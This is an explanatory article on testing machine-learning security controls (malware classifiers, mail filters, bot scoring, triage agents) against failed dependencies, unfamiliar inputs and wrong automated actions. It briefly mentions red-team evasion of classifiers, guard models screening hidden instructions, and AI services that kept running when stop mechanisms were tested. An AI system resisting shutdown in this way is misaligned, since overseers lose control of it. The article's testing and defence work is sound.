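# Testing AI-based security controls: failed dependencies, ambiguous inputs and wrong automated decisions

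## What AI-based security controls do, and what can go wrong around them

An AI-based security control detects, blocks or contains attacks on computers based on the output of a machine-learning model, a program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Such controls filter email, stop suspicious programs on laptops and identify website visitors that are automated scripts. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists sifting alerts, detecting anomalies and automatically locking down systems among the opportunities for AI in defense.

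Researchers and buyers mostly judge these controls by how well they classify known examples while the data sources and services they depend on are working. Testing them under strain means checking what happens when a data source or service fails, when an input is unclear or unlike the training data, and when the control acts on a wrong verdict. Someone must then use the results to decide whether to approve, restrict or reject the control.

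### One event, from collection to review

When an employee opens an email attachment and a program starts on the laptop, monitoring software records which files the program creates, which settings it changes and which other processes it launches. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, call this record a trace and describe how the control classifies it. The control turns the trace into features, which are numbers that the model can process. The model uses them to compute a score f(x), which estimates the probability that the program is malicious. If the score is at or above a threshold τ, the control labels the program "malicious". The operator chooses τ, and a higher value gives fewer false alarms but more missed malware.

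Antivirus products usually start with checks that need less computation, such as lists of known bad files, and send a behavioral model only the programs that those checks could not settle. The cases that reach the model are therefore harder than average.

A malicious verdict can trigger an automated action, which is one the control takes without a person's approval. Besides quarantining a file, a control may suspend a user's account or block an internet address, both of which Microsoft lists among the automatic responses of its Defender product. It may also isolate a computer by cutting it off from the network.

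Microsoft has published a timeline of how Microsoft Defender isolated a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company. A user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker's server. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. Defender then spent 102 seconds correlating the alerts and selecting a response. By 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the alerts, the computer could reach only Defender's management service. Nobody at QNET had approved the isolation. An analyst picked up the case afterwards, with a log of every step. The isolation had a time limit, and staff could have released the computer earlier. In this design, staff review an isolation only after it happens, so they can shorten a wrong one but cannot prevent it.

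### The main families of controls

Malware classifiers label programs as malicious or harmless, based on either the file itself or the program's behavior when it runs. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset of 3.2 million files. It describes each Windows program with 2,568 numbers, which cover features such as its size, the text strings inside it and the details of its digital signature.

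Mail filters do the same for messages. Google relies on machine learning for Gmail and feeds it users' reports. In 2024 the company added a large language model (a model that processes and generates text) that it had trained on phishing, malware and spam, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*.

Bot scoring estimates whether a request to a website comes from a person or from software. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and its *Bot scores* documentation describes a model that uses request headers, session characteristics and browser signals to produce a score from 1 to 99. Scores from 2 to 29 count as "likely automated". Cloudflare runs the model, but each customer writes the rules that block or challenge visitors based on the score. Cloudflare retrains the model often and warns that scores can shift, so a rule's effect can change without anybody editing it.

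Network anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks. It learns a baseline of normal traffic and flags departures from it, which may be harmless. Cloudflare offers an optional engine of this type but advises against using it on sites that expect a lot of traffic from other programs.

Language-model agents can perform alert triage, the first review of a security alert, which ends in closing the alert or passing it on for deeper investigation. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such agents with older monitoring software, which compares predefined streams of data with fixed thresholds. An agent can fetch more logs or widen the search to related users and machines. It works in a loop, observing the current state, selecting an action, carrying it out and using the result to choose the next one (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Based Agents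 for Software and Systems Security*). A closed alert may receive no further review, so an attack that the agent dismisses can continue (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*).

Guard models protect other AI systems. One may check a user's request to a chatbot for forbidden content or hidden instructions, while another checks the chatbot's answer before the user receives it. Guard models are one kind of guardrail. Haris Pylarinos, chief executive of the security company Hack The Box, defines guardrails in Computer Weekly's *Confidence in AI-powered cyber must be earned, not assumed* as constraints that limit a model's behavior and keep its outputs within acceptable bounds.

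### Counting errors at an invented firm

A hypothetical firm with 10,000 laptops illustrates the error rates. Its control scores 1,000,000 events a day, about 100 per laptop, and isolates a laptop whenever an event's score reaches the threshold. Only 100 of the 1,000,000 events are malicious.

A true positive is a malicious event that the control flags, and a false positive is a harmless event that it flags. The true-positive rate is the share of malicious events that the control flags, here 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, here 0.001%, or one in 100,000. A normal day then looks like this:

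| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious events | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless events | about 10 | about 999,890 |

Precision is the share of flagged events that are truly malicious:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 95 / (95 + 10) ≈ 90%

So on a day when everything works, the firm wrongly isolates about 10 laptops, or one in every thousand if each false positive falls on a different laptop. Microsoft says it isolates devices only at a threshold it maintains at 99% precision. To match that precision while catching the same 95 attacks, the firm could wrongly isolate only about one laptop a day, which would require a false-positive rate near 0.0001%.

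Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The firm's control gives the right verdict on more than 99.99% of events, but because malicious events are so rare, a control that never flagged anything would also be right 99.99% of the time. The false-positive rate can also mislead if it is reported without the number of harmless events. Studies of malware detection often report results at a false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean about 10,000 false alarms a day at this firm. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need rates below 0.1%.

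### Three kinds of strain

A dependency is anything the control needs but does not contain. The firm's control depends on the monitoring software on each laptop, the network that carries its records, outside services that rate a file's reputation, and the analysts who review its actions. Any of these can stop, slow down or deliver wrong data. The most troublesome result is a silent failure, in which the control keeps giving normal-looking answers and raises no alarm.

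An unclear or unfamiliar input can cause problems for a control even when all its dependencies work. Sometimes the evidence does not establish whether an event is malicious. For example, an administrator and an intruder may use the same remote-access program. In other cases the evidence would be clear to an expert, but the training data contained nothing like it. A difference between the training data and the data a model now receives is usually called distribution shift, or drift when it builds up over time.

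Users are directly affected when a control acts on a wrong verdict. A false positive in a report takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, but one that triggers isolation leaves someone without a working computer. The damage depends on how soon anyone notices, how many machines the control can act on before a limit stops it, and how easily staff can reverse the action.

Suppose the firm's control queries a reputation service to learn how many other companies have seen a file. One morning this dependency stops responding, and the control's software records the missing count as zero. Employees are installing a routine update to their accounting program at the time. The zero makes the update look like a file that nobody has ever seen, unlike any harmless update in the training data. Its score crosses the threshold, and the control wrongly takes the laptops offline. The analyst who opens the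 case finds a confident verdict and no error message.

Real products have the same problem. In Cloudflare's system, a score of 0 means that the model did not evaluate the request, and Cloudflare cautions that such a request is not necessarily safe or human. The next score, 1, is for traffic that is almost certainly automated. A customer's rule that blocked every score below 30 would therefore also block requests the model had not evaluated, while a rule for scores from 1 to 29 would let them pass. Whoever writes the rule decides, perhaps without noticing, whether it fails closed (blocks what it cannot judge) or fails open (lets it through). Some controls can also fail stale, which means they continue with the last data known to work. Missing data can also favour a benign verdict, as when the triage agents that Tsegai and colleagues studied treated an empty search result as support for closing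 an alert.

### What a held-out test score leaves out

Developers usually test a model on a held-out set of labeled examples, drawn from the same collection as the training data but not used in training. This test shows whether the model has learned anything beyond its training examples, and a model that fails it needs no further testing. But it leaves out most of the difficult conditions the model would face in use.

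Dependencies cannot fail in such a test because Joyce and colleagues distribute their dataset as finished feature vectors, which leaves no lookups to time out. The scoring also covers only the verdict, not its consequences. A false positive counts as one error whether it would have affected a spare laptop or the machine that runs the payroll, and whether staff would have corrected it in a minute or a week.

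Test sets tend to leave out unclear cases. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues discarded every file that they could not definitively label as malicious or benign. That is sensible for a benchmark, which needs dependable labels, but the firm's control cannot discard unclear files. Kaya and colleagues classed a program as borderline if between 1 and 19 antivirus engines flagged it. Such programs made up 27.7% of their test samples from real users' computers and 15.9% of those from standard collections.

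Detection scores fall most visibly when inputs are unfamiliar. Kaya and colleagues tested three published malware detector designs. When both training and test traces came from sandboxes, which are controlled environments for running suspicious programs, the detectors caught about 95% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate. On traces from real users' computers, sandbox-trained detectors caught about 17% at the same false-positive rate, while detectors trained on traces from real computers caught about 49%. The traces date from 2018, and the malware in them had already evaded a commercial product's other defenses, so the results apply to the last layer of an older system, not to a whole current product. Even so, the gap is far too wide to infer the field result from the laboratory one.

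Malware detectors can also become less accurate over time, some much more than others. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, trained 30 detectors on files from 2017 or earlier. They measured each detector's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malware caught and has a maximum of 1, first on held-out files and then on files dated 2019 to 2022. The best detector fell from 0.99 to 0.78. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, also started at 0.99 but fell to 0.52, so the held-out scores gave no sign of how much the two would differ on later files. The later files came from a separate collection, so age may not explain the whole fall.

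Harmless activity can drift within days. In *Whetstones* (2026), a behavioral detector tested on recordings from a network of 500 Windows computers had a false-positive rate of 0% on held-out data from the training period and between 5% and 24% one week later. By contrast, Joyce and colleagues' classifier still caught 94.48% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate on files from the 12 weeks after its training period. It did much worse on 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product in a large scanning service had at first missed. The area under its precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, dropped from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of that drop is due to the lower share of malware, which made up half of the ordinary test set and only about 2% of the harder one.

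### How this differs from red-teaming

Red-teaming tests whether an attacker can get past a defense. Nie and colleagues place it among the methods that assess deployed systems by trying to compromise them. A red team might pad a malicious file with harmless code until the classifier passes it. The tests described here cover failures that can happen without an attacker. For example, an expired certificate can cut off a log feed, and a model can treat a new version of an office program as unusual because it wasn't in the training data.

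Good results in one kind of test do not necessarily carry over to another. Ponte and colleagues scored malware detectors separately on performance over time and on resistance to deliberately altered malware. NGramConv, a small neural network, ranked second of the 30 detectors over time, with 0.70, but scored only 0.06 out of 1 against the altered files. Pylarinos wants buyers to examine how AI security tools fail as well as whether they work, but the evidence in his article comes from adversarial exercises, which are his company's business. Those exercises can reveal a weak safeguard without showing how a tool behaves when a reputation service it relies on is down.

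The two kinds of testing overlap in one case, when a control fails open after losing a service. An attacker who learns this has a reason to knock that service out, and a red team can use the finding as its starting point.

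## Listing the dependencies and deciding how the control should fail

Before anyone tests how a control handles failures, someone has to write down what it should do in each one. Suppose a tester at the firm with 10,000 laptops cuts off the reputation service, and the control isolates 300 of the laptops. Without a written expectation, the vendor can call this caution, the help desk can call it an outage, and nobody can tell from the test whether the control behaved correctly. A 2020 Google book chapter on resilient systems advises engineers to make such choices in advance, because an incident leaves little time to think them through.

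### Tracing one decision backwards

A practical way to find dependencies is to start from one automated action and work back through everything it needed. When the firm's control isolates a laptop, the laptop's monitoring software has carried out a command from a management server. The command crossed the network, and the laptop accepted it because the server presented a valid certificate. To check the certificate, the laptop needed a roughly correct clock. The server issued the command because a score reached the threshold in a configuration file. A model, perhaps running in the vendor's cloud, produced the score from features including the reputation count and the trace of the program's behavior.

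The list should also cover what is needed to undo the action. If the verdict was wrong, an analyst has to receive the case, log in to a console and send a release command, and the isolated laptop must still be able to receive it.

For each dependency, the firm records who runs it, how anyone would learn that it had failed, and whether the control needs it all the time or only at start-up. Google describes a system that is running but could not restart as "one process restart from disaster". For example, a control may run for days without the service that supplies its encryption keys and then fail to come back after a routine restart.

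A list that staff draw up from memory will have gaps. GitHub, which stores its own source code on github.com, gives the example of a script that repairs a broken database while the site is partly down. If the script downloads a tool from GitHub, the dependency is easy to spot. It is harder to spot if the script runs a tool already on the machine that checks GitHub for updates and hangs when it gets no reply, or if it calls another internal service that downloads from GitHub. According to GitHub, teams discovered many such dependencies only during an incident.

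GitHub's engineers now restrict only the deployment script's network access, so the machine can keep serving customers. They block lookups of chosen domains, log the command that triggered each blocked lookup, and get a list of every domain the script contacted. A firm could record its security control's connections in the same way and compare them with the hand-made list. The record will still miss any service that the control contacts only in rare conditions.

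### Shared and circular dependencies

Two products protect a firm less than they seem to if they share a dependency. Suppose two mail scanners are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If every failure comes from a cloud model that both scanners use, both are down at once for about 88 hours a year.

Leach (2026), in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, warns that products from different suppliers can depend on the same model, cloud or coordinating software. Buyers may not know that two products share a model. Leach recommends keeping an inventory of the models, versions, data sources and tools behind each important workflow, and signing contracts that require suppliers to announce model changes.

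In June 2025, an outage of Google's cloud, a shared dependency, affected OpenAI, Shopify and many others, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, lists the company's security operations product among the services that returned errors. The outage also took down Google's own status page for about an hour, according to another part of the report, which the Google customer Ventrata reposted. Some customers ran their monitoring on the same cloud and so received no signal that anything was wrong. The alarm for a dependency therefore belongs in the list too, along with whatever the alarm itself depends on.

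In a circular dependency, the tool for repairing a failure depends on the thing that failed. The firm's control might isolate the server that handles staff logins, which would stop analysts from logging in to the console that releases it. Cloudflare had a similar problem because it protects its internal systems with its own access products, so a network-wide outage could lock out the engineers who had to fix it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes how the company built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services and rehearsed them in April 2026 with more than 200 people. Its earlier emergency access covered few tools, and only a handful of people could use it.

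### Seven faults to try on each dependency

Testers often try only a complete outage, which is the easiest fault to cause and usually the easiest to notice. The table lists seven faults that could affect the firm's reputation service.

| Fault | What the firm's control receives |
|---|---|
| Absent | No reply, or a refused connection |
| Slow | A correct count, after the verdict was due |
| Stale | Last week's count |
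| Malformed | Text where the software expects a number |
| Empty | A valid reply with nothing in the count field |
| Partial | Counts for some files and not for others |
| Plausible but wrong | A normal-looking count that belongs to a different file |

An empty reply can do more damage than no reply, because software that handles a lost connection well may not be written to handle a blank field. The Google outage began when a policy update contained unintended blank fields, and the program that read them crashed, restarted and crashed again. Google had released the program region by region, but the gradual release never tested the faulty code, which ran only when such an update arrived.

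A control needs a time limit for replies, since one that waits indefinitely never reaches its failure rule. Postfix, a widely used mail server, allows an external filter 30 seconds to respond to most commands and 300 seconds to process a message's content. A filter that took four minutes over every message would stay within the 300-second limit while mail piled up behind it. For AI agents, AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* suggests that software stop calling a tool after, for example, five timeouts in a row or a minute in which half the calls fail, then try again after about 30 seconds. AWS recommends this cut-off for every external dependency, including those that have never caused trouble.

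Stale, partial and wrong data are the most likely to cause silent failures. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorts failures into those that trigger an alarm within minutes, those that someone discovers within hours or days, and those that stay silent until an audit or a complaint. Server faults usually fall into the first two groups. An out-of-date document index can go unnoticed for weeks, as can software that cuts off the end of a long input before passing it to a language model. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent. The figure is a rough guide at best, because the sample is small, covers few security products and includes the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which was not a machine-learning system.

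### What the control can do instead of deciding

Failing open lets work continue when a control fails. It suits a control with other defenses behind it, or one whose interruption would do more harm than a missed attack. After the June 2025 outage, Google planned to make the failed component, which checks requests against usage limits, fail open so that a broken check would no longer block requests. However, a control that fails open provides no protection while it is down, and users may not notice. MITRE's public catalog of software weaknesses includes failing open when a safer option is available.

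A control that fails closed blocks legitimate work as well as attacks. Many security designers treat failing closed as the default and cite a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on secure design. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle*, doubts that this default still holds for cars and aircraft, where refusing a command can be dangerous. Wagner (2005), in *A fun smackdown*, had earlier argued that there is no single right answer because organizations differ in how much they value availability.

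How much the control refuses also matters. The Linux Documentation Project's *Fail Safe* advises programs to reject requests they cannot handle, but not to shut down over malformed input, since an attacker could then stop the service by sending garbage. If the firm's laptop control strictly followed "fail closed", it would isolate every laptop it could not score, which in a full outage means all 10,000. Few firms would choose that, although a firm that decided against it might still sensibly refuse logins it cannot check.

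Failing stale, or continuing with the last saved data, often avoids the choice between blocking and allowing. Google's systems can save their last working configuration to disk and keep using it when they cannot fetch a new one, and Cloudflare has made this its first choice since its 2025 outages. This works well for things that change slowly, such as a model file or a threshold, but badly for the reputation of new files, because a count saved yesterday contains nothing about an update released this morning. Old data also helps attackers. If a control keeps using last week's list of revoked certificates, a certificate stolen and revoked since then still works. A rule for failing stale therefore needs a maximum age for the saved copy and a fallback for when that copy is too old or missing.

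A simpler backup rule might block attachments that can run as programs and let other mail through. It needs no cloud model, and staff can predict what it will do. But Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues against most backups of this kind, based on an outage around 2001. Each of Amazon's web servers kept recent shipping speeds in a local cache and queried the main database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and the web servers overwhelmed the database. The whole website went down, and so did the warehouses that used the same database. Simulating the failure on one server would not have revealed the problem.

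Amazon's backup was dangerous mainly because it shifted load onto a shared database. A mail rule that runs on the mail server and looks nothing up avoids that risk, but it can still become unreliable through lack of use, which Amazon and Google both warn about. Amazon's remedy is to run an essential backup constantly. The firm could apply its simple rule to all mail alongside the model and record both results, to learn the rule's error rates before needing it.

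Handing cases to a person makes sense for unforeseen situations, which automated rules cannot cover, but staff may not be able to review every case. If 100,000 messages arrive during an outage and each takes 30 seconds to review, reviewing them all would take about 833 hours. Ten analysts could review 2,400 messages in two hours. Analysts can therefore handle a small, well-chosen share of cases, and the firm still needs another rule for the rest.

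### Comparing the costs for a mail filter

The firm can compare the costs of failing open and failing closed, as in this example with invented figures. Its mail filter goes down for two hours, during which 100,000 messages arrive. If the filter fails open, later defenses stop 90% of the malicious messages. Employees click on 4% of the malicious messages that get through, and each click leads to a compromise that costs £50,000. If the filter fails closed, every message waits, and each delayed legitimate message costs £0.50 in lost time.

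Postfix has settings for both choices. By default, Postfix returns a temporary error when a filter fails, so the sending server tries again later. An administrator can instead configure it to accept mail as if the filter did not exist, hold mail in a queue, or reject it permanently. The £0.50 applies to the temporary error and the queue, because a permanent rejection could lose the message.

If p is the share of messages that are malicious, the expected costs are:

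failing open = 100,000p × 0.10 × 0.04 × £50,000 = £20,000,000p

failing closed = 100,000(1 − p) × £0.50 = £50,000(1 − p)

The two are equal when p = 50,000 / 20,050,000, or about 0.25%. Below that share, failing open is cheaper.

| Malicious share | Failing open | Failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £20,000 | £49,950 |
| 0.25% | £50,000 | £49,875 |
| 1% | £200,000 | £49,500 |

The number of messages cancels out of the comparison, so a longer outage changes the break-even share only if it changes the cost of each delay. It probably would, since an invoice delayed by two days matters more than one delayed by two hours. At £5 per delayed message, the break-even share rises to about 2.4%.

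The result is just as sensitive to the later defenses. If they use the same reputation service as the filter, and that service's failure caused the outage, they might stop nothing. Each malicious message would then cost £2,000 on average instead of £200, and the break-even share would fall to about 0.025%. The firm can't do this calculation properly until it has mapped its shared dependencies.

Average costs also do not show how large the worst loss could be. At a malicious share of 0.1%, failing open leads to no compromise in about two-thirds of outages, but each of the remaining outages costs at least £50,000. A firm that could not absorb such a loss may prefer to fail closed even where failing open is cheaper on average.

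### When an attacker can cause the outage

The calculation so far assumes that the mix of mail stays the same during the outage. An attacker who can disable the filter will send more malicious mail while it is down. Suppose the usual share is 0.1%, or 100 malicious messages in two hours, and the attacker adds 1,000. Failing open then costs 1,100 × £200 = £220,000, against £49,950 for failing closed. About 150 extra messages would be enough to reverse the choice.

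If attackers cause a fraction q of outages, adding 1,000 messages each time, and the rest are accidents, the average cost of failing open is £20,000 + £200,000q. This exceeds £49,950 once q passes about 15%. But q depends on the firm's choice, because failing open rewards attackers for causing outages. Past accidents are therefore a poor guide to how often the filter will fail once attackers know the design.

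Failing closed removes that reward, but it lets someone who only wants to disrupt the firm cost it about £50,000 per outage without writing any phishing messages.

A backup rule can reduce both incentives. Suppose the firm's rule holds 95% of malicious mail and 10% of legitimate mail until the filter returns. An accidental outage then costs about £6,000, and the attack with 1,000 extra messages costs about £16,000. In either case, failing open or closed would cost far more. These savings depend on error rates that the firm has to measure, and an attacker who knows the rule can write messages that pass it. Google warns that attackers may push a system toward its weaker option, and says that a backup with stronger security than the main system discourages them. It also prefers that each server detect its own failures, since an attacker could fake an outside signal and force every server into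 its failure mode.

### Ranking the failures

With 15 dependencies and seven faults, the firm has 105 cases before it considers two failures at once. Failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for finding and ranking possible failures, helps the firm decide which to test first. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) describes a process that starts with single components. Analysts list how each component can fail, what would cause the failure, how it would affect the component and the whole system, and what could prevent it.

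Analysts then usually rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detectability. The detectability scale is reversed, so 10 means nobody is likely to notice the failure before it does harm. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the failure with the highest number gets attention first.

The main objection to multiplying the three ratings is that they only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Quality Digest compares a failure with severity 10, likelihood 1 and detectability 9 to one with ratings of 1, 10 and 9. Both score 90, although the first could be a catastrophe and the second a frequent nuisance. Ciani and colleagues add that the products leave 88% of the scale empty and that as many as 24 combinations can share one number. When likelihood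 and detectability are both 8, one extra point of severity adds 64 to the product.

Adding the ratings is better in the one case where each step on every scale stands for the same multiple, such as ten times more frequent or ten times more costly. Adding the ratings is then equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. The 2018 edition of IEC 60812, the international standard for the method, includes this additive version. Adding closes the gaps between possible totals but creates more ties, with up to 75 combinations sharing a total.

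In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011), the statistician Donald Wheeler rejects the arithmetic altogether. He writes the ratings side by side as a code and sorts by severity first, then likelihood, then detectability. He considers five levels per scale enough, since they give 125 categories. He finds the likelihood rating very subjective and does not use the method himself, but thinks it can reveal oversights before a product has any operating data.

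On five-level scales, sorting strictly by severity puts a rare, obvious failure (code 511) ahead of a frequent, invisible one (code 455), even though the second is almost as severe. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* reports that the American and German car industries' joint 2019 handbook replaced the risk priority number with a lookup table, which assigns each combination of ratings one of three action priorities.

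A lookup table suits security controls best because the firm can write its own judgment into it. For example, the firm might give high priority to failures with severity 5 and to those with severity 3 or 4 that staff would struggle to notice, medium priority to other failures with severity 3 or 4, and low priority to those with severity 1 or 2.

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Detectability | Product | Priority |
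|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control isolates the login server, and staff cannot reach the release console | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | High |
| Control counts empty reputation replies as zero | 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | High |
| Slow lookups delay verdicts by a few seconds | 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 | Low |

Multiplying the scores would rank the slow lookups above the locked console. The firm also deliberately leaves likelihood out of its high-priority decisions, because an attacker can make a rare failure happen often.

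### Writing the test statement

The firm then writes a test statement for each high-priority failure, naming the fault, the expected behavior, the time limit and the pass mark. It sets all of these before the test. Otherwise, someone who wants the control approved can see four wrong isolations and decide that five would have been acceptable.

Bajaj makes a similar argument about AI systems in general, and wants legal, compliance and product staff to help set the tolerable failure rate before anyone chooses a model. But the paper's suggested rates do not suit security controls. Its strictest limit, for decisions such as medical triage, is one severity-weighted failure per 1,000 requests. The firm's control scores a million events a day, so that limit would allow 1,000 weighted failures daily.

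A statement for the empty reputation reply could read as follows.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Fault | For 30 minutes, the reputation service sends an empty reply to every query from 500 test laptops. During this time the laptops install a routine software update, and testers run 100 known malicious programs. |
| Expected behavior | The control records each count as unknown, never as zero. It uses a saved count less than 24 hours old if it has one. Otherwise it applies the backup rule and sends unclear cases to an analyst without isolating the laptop. |
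| Time limit | An alarm reaches the analyst on duty within 5 minutes. Normal scoring resumes within 10 minutes of the service's return. |
| Pass mark | The update causes no isolations. The control blocks at least 90 of the 100 malicious programs or sends them to an analyst. Every verdict from the outage carries a label showing that reputation data was missing. |

The test includes malicious programs because a control that had stopped working would isolate nobody and so pass the first part. The labels let analysts find and recheck the affected verdicts later. "Normal scoring" needs its own check, such as a set of files with known verdicts, because Leach does not count a system as recovered until someone has validated its behavior. The firm should write a similar statement for switching the control off. Several security chiefs told Leach that when they tested their stop mechanisms, some AI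 services kept running until staff had isolated them step by step.

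## Where to run the tests and how many trials are enough

The firm's test statement specifies 500 laptops and 100 malicious programs. It leaves open whether the laptops should belong to working employees and whether 100 programs are enough. Tests on live systems give more realistic results but put more at risk. The number of trials limits how much a test with no failures can prove.

### Five places to test

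| Place | What it can reveal | What it misses | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | How verdicts change when testers alter or remove a field | Delays, overload and staff reactions | Private data in the recordings |
| Laboratory copy | The whole chain from event to isolation and release, even with real malware | Real load, and settings that differ from the live ones | Live systems, if the copy still has a connection to them |
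| Shadow mode | Verdicts on today's activity | The effects of actions, since the copy takes none | Shared services, which receive extra queries |
| Small share of live systems | Effects on real users and staff | Rare types of machine, and failures that need many machines | Protection and working time on those machines |
| Full production | Overload and failures that spread | Conditions absent on the day, such as a month-end peak | The whole firm |

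In a replay, testers feed recorded events through the control again, for example with every reputation count removed. They can run the same events with and without the fault as often as they like. The recording has to start early enough in the chain, though. In the accounting-update example, replaying finished features would skip the software that turned the missing count into a zero. Recorded events also don't change in response to the control, whereas a real laptop stops sending most of its data once the control isolates it.

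A laboratory copy lets the control act, but testers need to check that it is separate from production. In The Secure Developer's *Security Chaos Engineering*, the security engineer Aaron Rinehart describes a bank that refused to run a failure test in production and instead shut down part of its messaging system in staging. A forgotten link between the two environments took production down too. The outage did little harm because everyone who could repair the system was already in the room.

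In shadow mode, a second copy of the control receives live events and records its verdicts without acting on them. Testers can cut off the copy's access to reputation data while the original keeps protecting the laptops. Nobody knows the correct verdicts for live events in advance, so analysts have to check a sample. The copy can also overload a service that the original needs if it retries failed lookups too often.

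Netflix tests on a small share of live users. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. Netflix's testing platform randomly assigns 1% of users to a control group and 1% to a fault group, with separate servers for each. For the fault group, every call to the service returns an error. The platform then compares how many videos start successfully in each group. A busy evening affects both groups alike, so it does not distort the comparison.

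Small groups can miss problems that affect few machines. At Netflix, a fault on one uncommon brand of television would barely change the total number of videos started. If 20 of the firm's 10,000 laptops run a payroll program, a random group of 100 has about an 82% chance of including none of them. Testers can deliberately include payroll laptops, but that exposes a larger share of those laptops to the fault, which Basiri and colleagues were reluctant to do.

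Some failures, like Amazon's database overload, appear only when many machines act at once. Only a test at full scale, in production or in a very large laboratory, could reproduce them.

### Breaking security controls on purpose

Netflix developed chaos engineering while moving to Amazon's cloud. Engineers who practice it deliberately cause failures to learn how a large system responds. Rinehart applied the idea to security as chief security architect at UnitedHealth Group, an American health company. Colleagues would bring him two different diagrams of the same system, so he could not be sure the controls he recommended would work in that system.

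Rinehart's team wrote ChaoSlingr, an open-source tool that made unauthorized changes to network ports on the company's cloud systems. The team expected the firewalls to block every change, but the firewalls blocked only about 60%, because the settings in two environments had drifted apart. A cheap configuration-management tool caught every change. The security team received an alert but could not tell which machine it concerned, and finding out could have taken up to three hours. Rinehart does not give the number of trials, so the 60% figure is anecdotal. The incomplete alert was arguably the more useful finding, since a test of the firewalls alone would have missed it.

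Optum stopped maintaining the tool and archived it in April 2019, according to its *ChaoSlingr* page. Rinehart and Kelly Shortridge published a short book on security chaos engineering in 2020, according to TechTarget's *Why chaos engineering testing makes sense for cybersecurity*. Shortridge discusses the later full-length book, *Security Chaos Engineering: Sustaining Resilience in Software and Systems*, in Screaming in the Cloud's *Creating A Resilient Security Strategy Through Chaos Engineering with Kelly Shortridge*.

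*Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a widely used statement of the method, divides an experiment into four steps. Testers define the system's normal state in measurable terms, predict that this state will continue despite a fault, cause the fault, and try to disprove the prediction by comparing a group with the fault to one without it.

The firm normally has about 10 wrong isolations a day across 10,000 laptops, or about 0.01 per half hour in a group of 500. To test the prediction that blank reputation replies will not raise this rate, testers blank the replies for one group of 500 and leave another group unchanged. Even one wrong isolation in the first group would be worth investigating.

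Rinehart advises teams to run only experiments that they expect to pass, because they can just fix a weakness they already know about. He told Software Engineering Radio that he had never seen an experiment succeed at the first attempt, although he co-founded a company that sells tools for this work. In one of his examples, an engineer at Pinterest switched off logging on individual services. The team expected to notice immediately but did not. Rinehart says this is because most teams watch the total volume of logs, which barely changes when one service stops logging.

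Practitioners disagree about whether such experiments belong in production. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* strongly prefers live traffic because systems behave differently under real use. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 practitioner sources and linked only 16 to running experiments in production and 35 to containing the damage. Several of the sources recommended a test environment that closely matches production. Vendors wrote 32 of the 50, so the counts partly reflect what companies want to sell. In O'Reilly's *Production Security in SCE*, Rinehart and Shortridge argue for production tests but expect most teams to start in development or staging.

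Testing in production is harder to justify for security controls than for video streaming. A real attack may succeed while a firm's malware detector is disabled for a test, whereas viewers lose only their place in a film when Netflix disables its bookmarks. Deliberate false alarms can also teach staff to take alerts less seriously, as Thoughtworks' *Security Chaos Engineering* (2018) warns. The firm should therefore use replay and laboratory tests to study the control's verdicts, and save live tests for questions about real load or staff reactions.

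### Safeguards for a live test

Even careful experiments can have wider effects than planned. According to O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, Netflix engineers sometimes had to make an emergency stop because a fault reached more users than they intended. The same text notes that the Chernobyl disaster began with a test of backup power for the coolant pumps.

A live test therefore needs an automatic stop condition that uses fresh data. Netflix's ordinary monitoring data was about five minutes old, so its testing platform used a separate feed that updated every second. The platform's designers also had to raise the error threshold for stopping a test considerably, because one malfunctioning device alone could produce many errors. The firm might stop its test at the second wrong isolation in the fault group, at any unexplained isolation outside that group, or at the first sign of a real attack.

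Testers should limit the total number of systems affected by all experiments combined. Netflix allows its experiments to affect no more than 5% of traffic in any region. It runs them only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and never while it is moving traffic away from a region that is having problems. For a first live test, the firm could cut its group from 500 laptops to 100 and block the control from isolating more than five of them.

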